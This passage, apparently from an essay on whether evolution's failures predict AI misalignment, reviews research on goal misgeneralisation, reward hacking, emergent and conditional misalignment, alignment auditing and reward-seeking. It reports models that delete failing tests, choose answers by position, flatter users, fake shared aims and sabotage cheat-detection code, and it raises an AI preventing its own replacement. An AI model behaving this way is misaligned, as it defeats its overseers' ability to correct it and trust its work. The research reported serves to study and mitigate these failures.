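The kind of shift also depends on what the learner can sense. For a learner that can tell fruit from sucralose, this is covariate shift, because fruit is still nourishing, sucralose still is not, and only their frequencies have changed. A learner that senses only sweetness receives the same input from both, so for it the probability that a sweet food is nourishing has dropped from 99% to 30%, which is concept shift. It is also label shift, since only the proportions of the two kinds of food have changed. Weighting by input is useless here, because every sweet food gets the same weight.

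*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) proves a general version of this. When a learner discards some of its information, covariate shift is guaranteed to remain covariate shift only if the discarded information did not help predict the correct output in training. The proof assumes that everything in deployment had some chance of occurring in training.

Language models can have the same difficulty. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that converting text into the numbers a model works with almost inevitably loses information, and that established corrections deal only with shifts the model can observe. Some information is also missing from the text itself. A novelist and a murderer can type the same question about poisons, so a change in who is asking can change the best answer without changing the prompts.

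Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, set a limit on how badly a rule learned in one environment can perform in another. Its error in the new environment is at most the sum of three quantities, apart from an allowance for limited samples:

- the rule's error in the old environment;
- how different the two sets of inputs look to the kinds of rule the learner can use;
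- the combined error, across both environments, of the best single rule available to the learner.

The bound adds this last quantity to the discussion of weights. If no available rule works in both environments, training in the old one can't be expected to produce a rule that works in the new one.

A learner that senses only sweetness can't tell past sweet foods from present ones, so the difference between its inputs is zero. Its best single rule is that sweet food is nourishing, which was wrong 1% of the time in the past and is wrong 70% of the time now, for a combined error of 71%. A learner that can tell nourishing sweet foods from empty ones can follow a perfect rule, so its combined error is zero, but its past and present inputs differ by 69 percentage points. More experience with empty foods would help this second learner, while the first needs a better sense of taste.

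Modern humans fall between the two. Many buy sucralose because they know from the label that it has no calories, but their pleasure in its sweetness still depends mostly on the taste. Giving a learner better information can correct its beliefs without changing what it wants.

### Losing competence and losing the goal

A system in a new environment may lose competence and do nothing useful, or it may stay competent and pursue the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In the paper's CoinRun experiment, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level still ran to the end after the researchers moved the coin.

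The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, and it had to avoid enemies and obstacles on the way. A program generated the levels, so their layouts varied widely even in training. On the test levels, the agent got past the obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin. In slides about the work, Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a loss of competence, in which changes to the image's contrast corrupt the agent's visual input.

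The agent still picked up many coins by accident. In a replication described in *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, while a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%. The small difference could be due to the agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with a small share of the coins in random places. A share of 2% greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. This supports the critics' argument that diverse training data can prevent the problem, but the diversity has to be of the right kind. The original levels were already varied, and that variety taught the agent to handle obstacles but not to pursue the coin. Random placement helped because it separated the coin from the end of the level.

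The amount of diversity required also differs between tasks. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to seek coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

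Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when only the proportions of familiar objects change. In another of their experiments, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were worthless.

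Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why training can fail to correct a wrong goal when the cases that expose it are rare. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training accepts any system within some margin of the best possible average. A system with the wrong goal can pass if the fraction of situations in which it does badly is no larger than that margin. In the sweetness example, empty foods are 1% of sweet foods, so a process that tolerates a 1% shortfall could leave the taste for sweetness unchanged. The theorem shows that the wrong goal can survive but does not establish how likely this is.

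They also studied a method that trains the agent on the situations where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. An ideal version provably avoids the problem. Existing versions reduced it in experiments but sometimes still failed, and the method assumes that developers can create those situations and score them correctly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example in which the scoring is perfect but the goal is still ambiguous. Even if human engineers label every training case correctly, an AI could learn either to report the truth or to report what an engineer would believe. The two goals differ only when the engineer would be mistaken.

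### The same failure in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a language-model counterpart of CoinRun. They turned school-level maths problems into multiple-choice questions, with the correct answer always at option A, and trained models to answer them. Every rewarded answer was correct, but a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled.

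Many of the models had learned to choose A. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose it 94% of the time and got 31% of the answers right, compared with 26% and 82% after training on shuffled answers. Some models kept at least part of their ability to do the maths, working out the correct answer in their written reasoning but then choosing A anyway. In one Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, this happened on 66% of problems according to an AI judge, but on only 19% according to a simpler check of the numbers in the reasoning.

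The habit also spread to other subjects. A smaller Qwen model chose A on 77% of 50 general questions about topics such as biology and logic, up from 27%. When Mishra and colleagues gave it a choice between a harmful act and honest work, it picked the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B, so it had learned to prefer a position rather than harm.

Larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but the Llama result shows that size was not the only factor. The training may also have made the shortcut unusually easy to learn. At first it rewarded answers that gave only a letter, and option A was always correct, which would be rare in practice. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers corrected some models, but in two of its three training runs, the smaller Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of the general questions.

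A model can treat identical questions differently if something marks them as belonging to another setting. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions with a B label fell from 40% to zero, because the training had selected Alice. In a version with dates, a model trained on tasks from 2025 performed poorly on tasks from 2026, and training on 2026 tasks did not fix its performance on those from 2027. The researchers planted these behaviours, so the experiments show that reward can select a behaviour that fails elsewhere, but not that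 ordinary training produces one.

There is also evidence that developers could predict some of these failures. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, most in two stages with a different target in each. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, many of which were new. For about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a simple ranking of objects for each agent correctly predicted which object it would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and a model with few parameters could predict much of the agents' behaviour from their training history.

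This is some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an AI's eventual preferences are practically impossible to predict, though agents in small mazes are very different from a mature AI. The results also depend heavily on the details. Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

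### Classifying the human case

The human case includes all five kinds of shift. Ancestral humans ate sugar in fruit and honey, so its present abundance is covariate shift. Snakes look the same but are rare in cities, so a curved shape in the grass is now more likely to be a hose, which is label shift. Sucralose was outside the support of ancestral experience. Contraception is concept shift in the broad sense that includes changed consequences. People caused most of these changes themselves, so much of the shift is also self-induced.

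In terms of reproduction, the main human failure is closer to goal misgeneralisation than to lost competence. People who use contraception usually understand what it does. They plan careers and save for houses, using abilities that once helped their ancestors raise children. Short-sightedness, by contrast, is a loss of competence.

The critics' case for diverse training data is therefore stronger for some human drives than for others. If sweet foods with little nutritional value had been common in the past, selection might have favoured people who could tell them from nutritious ones, provided that some mutation made the difference detectable. Without such a mutation, more variety would only have made sweetness a poorer guide to nutritional value. AI developers have the advantage that they can often add the missing information to the input, but they have to realise that it is missing.

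### One training run or two

The classification so far treats modern humans as an old system in a new environment, a description Pope rejects. Genes build a brain that finds certain experiences rewarding, and the brain then learns from its own experience throughout the person's life. Pope calculates that, at a conservative two updates a second, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Someone born in Chicago last century never lived on the savannah, so their brain was not trained there and then deployed in Chicago.

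On this account, ancestral and modern humans come from two training runs with much the same design but different data, so we would expect them to differ. A child who tastes ice cream finds it rewarding and learns to seek more. This is ordinary learning from reward, not a case of behaviour that was good in training and bad in deployment. A developer who did not want an AI to learn the equivalent habit could avoid rewarding it.

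Pope argues that evolution went wrong because of an arrangement no sensible developer would copy. To copy it, a developer would have to build a learner whose own reward ignored human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than went into designing it, and let it run without supervision. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, so other manufacturers have almost nothing to learn from its accidents.

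The main reply is that selection trained the reward circuitry itself. People are born with taste receptors and brain circuits that respond to them, both of which evolved in an environment without sucralose. When someone first tasted sucralose, this circuitry responded to the new input much as it would have to fruit. For the circuitry, the ancestral environment was training and modern life is deployment. Pope's account explains how a child learns to seek ice cream given that it is rewarding, but not why it is rewarding, which is what selection is supposed to explain.

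The reply does not restore the whole comparison, since developers can change the rewards partway through training, which natural selection could not do within a person's lifetime. But developers can avoid rewarding bad behaviour only if someone recognises it, and the reward models that stand in for human judges can miss it too.

Learning within a lifetime can also produce goals that differ from reward. Few parents would accept a device that gave them endless pleasure if it meant their child's death, even though the device would stimulate their reward circuits more than the child does. An AI might similarly keep caring about things it learned to value in training instead of seeking reward for its own sake, which would be good if it had learned to value the right things.

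Which description fits depends on the drive:

| Drive or behaviour | Better description | Comparable case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure in a sweet taste | Trained, then deployed | A fixed reward model scores a new kind of answer |
| Craving for one brand of ice cream | Two training runs | A model acquires a habit from new training data |
| Sexual desire when using contraception | Mostly trained, then deployed | A model's usual action has a new consequence |
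| Lack of attraction between kibbutz children raised together | Both | A familiar training method produces a different goal from new data |
| Wish for a small family | Mostly two training runs | A new model learns different priorities from new text |

The kibbutz case fits both descriptions because selection produced a rule for learning whom to avoid, and a new kind of childhood then gave that rule unusual data. The wish for a small family is harder to classify because people learn it partly from others but may also be responding to crowding or competition through older mechanisms.

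If an AI resembles the cases where a system is trained and then deployed, the danger is that the fixed system will respond to a new input as it did to an old one. Developers therefore need to test it on inputs where the intended goal and its substitutes would lead to different behavior. If the AI instead resembles the cases with two training runs, a method that once produced a well-behaved model may produce a different one from new data, so evidence about the old model's goals may not apply to the new one.

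Both dangers appear in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues. Training the same model on ordered answers in one run and shuffled answers in another gave different results, which fits Pope's description. Testing the model trained on ordered answers with shuffled ones meant deploying it in a new environment, and it failed there. An AI that keeps learning after release could face both dangers at once, since its existing drives would respond to new situations while those situations changed its drives. It would then be much more like a human growing up in the modern world, unless its developers kept control of what it learned from.

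## What developers control: training data, testing and retraining

Developers can control much of what an AI learns, and MacAskill's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats this as a reason to distrust the comparison with evolution. Evolution, he argues, was not trying in any meaningful sense to produce organisms that would maximise their fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will try to do the equivalent. He lists four things they can do that evolution could not:

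- watch an AI behave in a very wide range of environments, including some chosen to make it fail;
- shape an individual mind in fine detail throughout training;
- use interpretability tools, which give a partial view of a network's inner workings;
- train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution rewarded heavily.

In an answer posted under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill says he has put the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10% and wants to slow development at its most dangerous stage. He objects that the book gives no good reason to be confident that current alignment work will fall short.

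Developers already automate much of the testing on his list. Before a release, they have one language model, the auditor, converse with the new model in many scenarios and look for bad behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) tried to improve such auditors by training them on models with a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions. With the first two scoring methods, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Scoring pairs of investigations against each other worked better, as long as some of the models had no hidden behaviour. A small auditor trained this way matched a much stronger model. But Rosu and Wang also cite evidence that the auditing systems companies use largely fail against models deliberately prepared to resist them.

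### Dogs and hens

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, thinks that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection because developers shape training deliberately. If humans were bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely show both qualities across the whole present range of human behaviour. He finds it plausible that, if the smartest of these friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, the programme would break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

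Dogs are the hopeful example of selective breeding. According to the essay on selective breeding published in January 2026, they have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and human faces trigger a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. The essay argues that AI developers should do better than dog breeders because they don't have to wait for a useful variation to appear. Developers also choose what to reward, while parents have to raise children whose brains sometimes reward cruelty or cheating.

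Dog breeders also get traits they did not select for, such as the breathing problems of pugs and bulldogs. A member of MIRI's staff illustrated the risk with tigers. A tiger's orange coat hides it from deer, which cannot easily tell orange from green, but nothing in its evolution penalised being conspicuous to humans. Training may likewise shape an AI only in the respects that developers check, and an AI can vary in many more respects than a dog. A critic replied that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that developers can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want. In the critic's view, the danger is choosing the wrong examples. The staff member answered that nobody yet knows which examples are right, and that even the right ones would not be enough.

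Hen breeding is a cautionary example of selection. Breeders used to select the individual hens that laid the most eggs, but some of these laid more because they bullied the others. Their descendants were so aggressive that farmers had to clip their beaks or cage them separately. *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an experiment in which researchers bred from the best groups of hens instead. After six generations, average survival had risen from 160 to 348 days, and the weight of eggs per bird from 5.3 to 13.3 kilograms. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the new line had died, compared with 54% of a control group and 89% of a commercial line with unclipped beaks.

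The breeders wanted productive farms but measured the productivity of each hen. Developers who score AI agents one at a time and then deploy them in teams could make the same mistake. The hens also show that selection can quickly undo such a mistake once someone measures the group's productivity. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that researchers designed the experiment to produce this effect, and that few animals live as crowded together as caged hens. Breeders of cows, apples and wheat mostly ignore effects on the group, and their yields still rise reliably.

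Breeding also requires the breeder to stay in control. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and AI, accepts that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

### The retraining loop

Suppose a coding assistant sometimes deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. Its developers could correct it in five steps.

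1. **Observe.** A user reports a deleted test, or an automated check finds one.
2. **Diagnose.** The developers discover that the reward in training depended on how many tests failed, so deleting a test raised the score.
3. **Change the data or the reward.** They score the assistant on a copy of the tests that it cannot edit, and add tasks in which the right response is to admit that the program still fails.
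4. **Retrain.** They continue training the model or train a new one.
5. **Recheck.** They run the original cases, new cases of the same kind and a range of ordinary tasks, in case the correction has damaged something else.

Developers can sometimes predict what step 4 will do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to forecast which behaviours will spread during reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model tries things and earns rewards. The forecast combines how common a behaviour is beforehand with how much advantage the reward gives it. For the reward itself, the report uses the equation

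dR/dt = κησ_R

where R is the average reward and σ_R is how much the rewards vary (their standard deviation) within a group of the model's attempts. Like the breeder's equation, this makes progress depend on the remaining variation. If every attempt earns the same reward, training has nothing to select. The researchers estimated the constant κη from a single run, and its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the gains across 318 runs. They then used filters and changes to the reward to suppress habits such as formulaic templates and unnecessary formatting. These habits are easy to see and fairly harmless, so they are a favourable case for the method.

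### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI went through much of this loop in public in the spring of 2025. Over 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. It praised absurd business plans and encouraged users' anger and doubts. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

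OpenAI published its diagnosis on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block future releases.

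The rollback began three days after the full release. Natural selection has no equivalent remedy. But restoring an old model removes only new faults and leaves any that the old model already had. A commenter on *A reply to MacAskill* suggests that the Chinese developer Moonshot made the best attempt at solving the underlying problem, by relying on checkable answers and the model's criticism of its own work instead of human ratings.

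OpenAI could correct ChatGPT's flattery because the problem was easy to notice and the company still had the old version. The flattery was blatant and reached many users. A model that flattered only a few vulnerable people might have gone unnoticed for months. OpenAI could switch everyone back to the old version, although this could not undo bad advice that someone had already followed. If an AI could prevent its own replacement, its developers would not be able to switch back in this way.

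Retraining can fix a fault only if developers can find data or rewards that distinguish the behaviour they want from the behaviour they don't, and if the improvement extends beyond those examples. OpenAI could avoid this problem at first because it had a better model to go back to, but a developer has to solve it if every version of its model has the same fault.

### Faults that appear late

Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, objects that MacAskill's list answers an argument the book does not make. On his reading, chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses evolution only to show that training affects preferences in complicated and poorly understood ways. The conclusion that alignment is unrealistically difficult also depends on the claims that some of the unexpected effects, which he and the book call "complications", are hard to spot and some are hard to patch. The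 book also says that some appear only after an AI has thought and learned a great deal, has reflected on and corrected itself, or has built new AIs.

These late complications would make the retraining loop fail even if developers ran it perfectly. A model that will change its aims after a year of reflection may have no bad aim to find when developers test it. Gillen accepts that MacAskill's tools can be seen as ways to detect and repair complications, but he thinks current techniques are not good enough, because language models' oddities persist. He adds that MacAskill ignores the late complications, although the book's conclusion depends on them.

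Commenters on Gillen's post mostly disputed his reading of the book. One asked which of MacAskill's tools could not apply within a single training run. Gillen replied that he meant gradient descent alone, without people looking at the results and making adjustments. The commenter thought very few readers would understand the book that way, and that if its argument was so narrow, its authors needed to explain what happens when developers do look and adjust. Gillen could not remember such an explanation either, but considered it unimportant for a general audience. He argued that if faulty goals are hard to recognise from behaviour and patches often fail to generalise, readers can work out the rest.

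Another commenter found Gillen's outline of the argument clarifying but thought him too harsh on MacAskill, because it is fair to summarise a book by its main argument. Gillen concedes that chapter 4 does not support the claim that complications are hard to patch. Experiments on language models provide better evidence about that claim.

### Corrections that hold only in some contexts

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training models to write insecure computer code without warning the user also led them to praise Nazis, lie and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Several ways of preventing it seemed to work, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that the corrected models could still misbehave when questions resembled the bad training data.

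In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them harmless and 20% for fish dishes containing poison. Asked "How do I make a quick buck?", the model never gave a misaligned (harmful or malicious) answer. When the question mentioned the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

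The researchers also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when it was told to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25%. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. The helpful conversations had taught the model how to behave in conversations, but it still gave misaligned answers when a request looked like programming.

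Training on good data after the bad data worked much better. After 10,000 helpful examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the code formatting, about ten times the rate without it. Even a tester who thought to use that formatting would have only about a one in three chance of seeing a misaligned answer in a hundred questions.

Anthropic found a similar problem in training much closer to its normal practice. In a study published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the program exit early in a way that the testing software counted as success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production environments that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to cooperate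 with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, which used human preferences to guide its answers to chat-style prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, where it had to use tools over many steps.

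*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists the three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study. The first was to prevent the model from cheating. The second was to make the safety training more diverse, which directly supports the critics' case. The third was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it can cheat without learning that it is the kind of AI that breaks rules. This reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated in nearly every case.

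Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can also leave hidden triggers. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models nearly always said they were Hitler when given that instruction, and rarely or never did without it. Some also said so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. Results varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

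Inoculation worked better when the model trained on answers it had written itself, as it does in reinforcement learning. In a test with false answers to trivia questions, this cut GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers to the exact inoculation prompt from 22% to 12%, and similar prompts no longer produced misaligned answers. Training on self-written answers did not help every model. Including the model's written reasoning in the training data also reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them.

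Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and the severe misbehaviour in Anthropic's study may depend on details of the training. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated that study with openly available models, the models cheated consistently but became misaligned less consistently. The experiments show that a clean result on standard tests is weak evidence that a correction works across the full range of deployment conditions, but they do not show how often commercial models have hidden faults of this kind.

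### Corrections that carried over

Other corrections have generalised well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents run the retraining loop. Each agent took one failure, such as deception or sycophancy, searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and measured the result on public tests. The best methods produced significant improvements across ten failures, and the improvements also appeared on a test the agents had not used, in long automated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did not do as well as the agents.

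This makes the loop faster and cheaper, which strengthens the critics' fourth premise, that developers can retrain a system that misbehaves. But every failure in the study already had a public test, so someone had noticed it and worked out how to measure it. Automation would help much less with a fault that nobody had thought to look for.

Developers can also reward good conduct in general instead of correcting faults one by one. OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and reported broad improvements on other alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated this with an open 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The model showed the traits on subjects outside the training scenarios and became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. Two newer models improved much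 less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough for these models, which also had less room to improve.

### What diverse training favours

Diverse training data is the critics' main remedy for distribution shift, but it may also encourage reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, with which it is often confused. Reward hacking is earning a high reward by doing something the designers did not intend, such as deleting a failing test. Reward-seeking is working out what will earn a high reward and then doing it. A reward-seeking model can behave well. For instance, it may notice that it could rig a test but do the honest work because it expects the grader to catch it, in which case its good behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader.

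Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread in reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a training run has 10,000 steps, and each step in which a strategy earns reward multiplies its weight by 1.001. Each trick that works in only one environment starts with 100 times the weight of reward-seeking. If the whole run uses one environment, its trick and reward-seeking grow by the same factor, so the trick keeps its 100-fold lead. Now suppose the run is divided equally among ten environments, each with its own trick. Each trick earns reward in 1,000 steps and grows by a factor of about 2.7. Reward-seeking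 earns reward in all 10,000 steps and grows by a factor of about 22,000, so it ends with roughly 80 times the weight of any one trick.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model. If training is diverse enough, reward-seeking can dominate by the end, no matter how rare it was at the start.

The same calculation applies to any strategy that works everywhere, including honestly doing what the user asked. If the rewards were accurate in every environment, honest work would earn as much reward as reward-seeking and would probably start out far more common. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where the rewards are faulty, because a reward-seeking model will exploit the faults and an honest one won't. Developers who add many new environments need to check the rewards in each, or the added variety could strengthen reward-seeking instead of honest work.

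The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions chose what the grader wanted more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Neither experiment varied the diversity of the training, so the prediction about diversity still needs a direct test.

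### Teaching reasons

No set of examples can cover every situation, so Anthropic also tries to teach its models why they should behave in certain ways. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. This document replaced a list of separate principles with a long explanation of the conduct Anthropic wants and the reasons for it. It still includes a few firm rules for cases where a mistake would be especially harmful, such as helping someone build a weapon that could kill large numbers of people.

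The constitution asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the present period of AI development, because training is imperfect and a model might have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. A model that accepted this reason could work out that it also applied to a kind of monitoring invented later, whereas a list of forbidden acts, such as switching off a monitor, would give it no guidance there.

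Anthropic also worries that training Claude to follow narrow rules can have bad effects on its behaviour more broadly. The constitution's example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when this would not serve the person. Claude might conclude from such training that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, and act that way in other situations. This worry is reasonable, given that misbehaviour has spread from insecure code to medical advice.

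However, a model can know a reason without acting on it. Language models can explain evolutionary fitness better than most humans, whom selection shaped for it, but this knowledge need not affect what the models do. A model that had learned to seek reward could give all the explanations in the constitution whenever it expected a grader to value them. Developers could distinguish such a model from one that accepted the reasons by using the method of Højmark and colleagues, which is to convince the model that its grader rewards something else and see whether its behavior changes.

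## Whether broad pretraining leaves little that is new

Developers design post-training, but a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote for one another. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, count 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 25,000 years to finish them. Critics of the evolutionary comparison infer that hardly any request can be truly new to such a model, because it has read about almost anything its users are likely to mention, whereas human ancestors had no experience of sucralose.

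### Good behaviour in unseen situations

A stronger version of the argument allows that some situations are new. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training data, often after giving it new tools. (The three founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, and were answering people who say their work will destroy the world.) Users rarely, if ever, catch an AI plotting to kill everyone. If leaving the training distribution exposed hostile aims, some should have appeared by now. Broad pretraining would explain why they haven't. A new situation can be made up of things the model already understands, so the model's good conduct carries over.

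Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train a chatbot until it sounds friendly, so its friendly tone is weak evidence about what is going on inside it. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They call a theory that can fit any behaviour unfalsifiable.

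The cookie example works because people know a lot about coworkers, who almost never poison anyone. Nobody has a similar record for AIs far more capable than today's. Still, a very large number of harmless conversations is evidence of something. Suppose a model with hostile aims revealed them in a fraction p of its conversations. The chance that n conversations would reveal nothing is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

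If a hostile model revealed itself at random in one conversation in a million, the chance of seeing no hostility in ten million conversations would be about 1 in 22,000. A clean record therefore nearly rules out such a model, provided that people would notice the hostility. It does not rule out a model that would act only when it could succeed, because the chance of that model revealing itself would have been zero in every conversation so far. S.K., a commenter who reposted the essay with objections inserted, similarly argues that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying.

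Barnett and colleagues can fairly say that no observation of current models could count against this hypothesis. That makes it hard to test, though it could still be true. Another commenter on the essay argues that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, and that it is still legitimate to reason about them in advance.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite is human rather than alien. They say the chatbot Grok, for example, was imitating a real person when it called itself "MechaHitler". S.K. replies that GPT-4o kept writing about spirals, which is hard to trace to any human drive. But even if Barnett and colleagues are right about where the misbehaviour comes from, that makes broad pretraining less reassuring, since the training text teaches a model about Hitler as well as about kindness.

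### Three measures of novelty

Suppose a user asks a language model, "A shepherdess must ferry a fox, a duck and a sack of barley over a canal. Her barge has room for everything at once. How many crossings does she need?" Whether the question is new depends on how one measures novelty.

One measure is exact overlap, the length of the word sequences that also occur in the training data. A suffix array makes it practical to search trillions of tokens for these sequences. It lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. A program looks up a phrase by finding where it would go in the list, as a reader does with a word in a dictionary. The longest match for the start of the phrase is in one of the two neighbouring entries. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that does this for 5 trillion tokens. The engine can also predict text by finding the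 longest sequence at the end of a prompt that occurs in the data and checking what followed it there. This method predicts 47% of tokens correctly.

OLMoTrace uses the same engine to match a model's answers to text in its training data. In a story that OLMo wrote in the style of Tolkien, the words "I'm going on an adventure" matched fan fiction about hobbits. In a correct answer to a competition maths problem, one line of calculation matched the post-training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer.

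The shepherdess's question would probably share only short phrases with the pretraining data, so measuring exact overlap would make it look new. Much of that novelty is superficial, since replacing the usual wolf with a fox doesn't change the underlying problem. Exact matching has the same weakness with computer code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a copied program breaks longer matches into fragments that many documents share, and OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first.

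A measure based on meaning avoids this. A neural network can turn each text into a list of numbers, called its representation, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The shepherdess's question would probably score as very similar to the old puzzle about a farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, and therefore as familiar. But the farmer needs seven crossings because his boat carries only one item at a time, while the shepherdess needs one. A representation that captures the general subject may barely reflect the detail that determines the answer.

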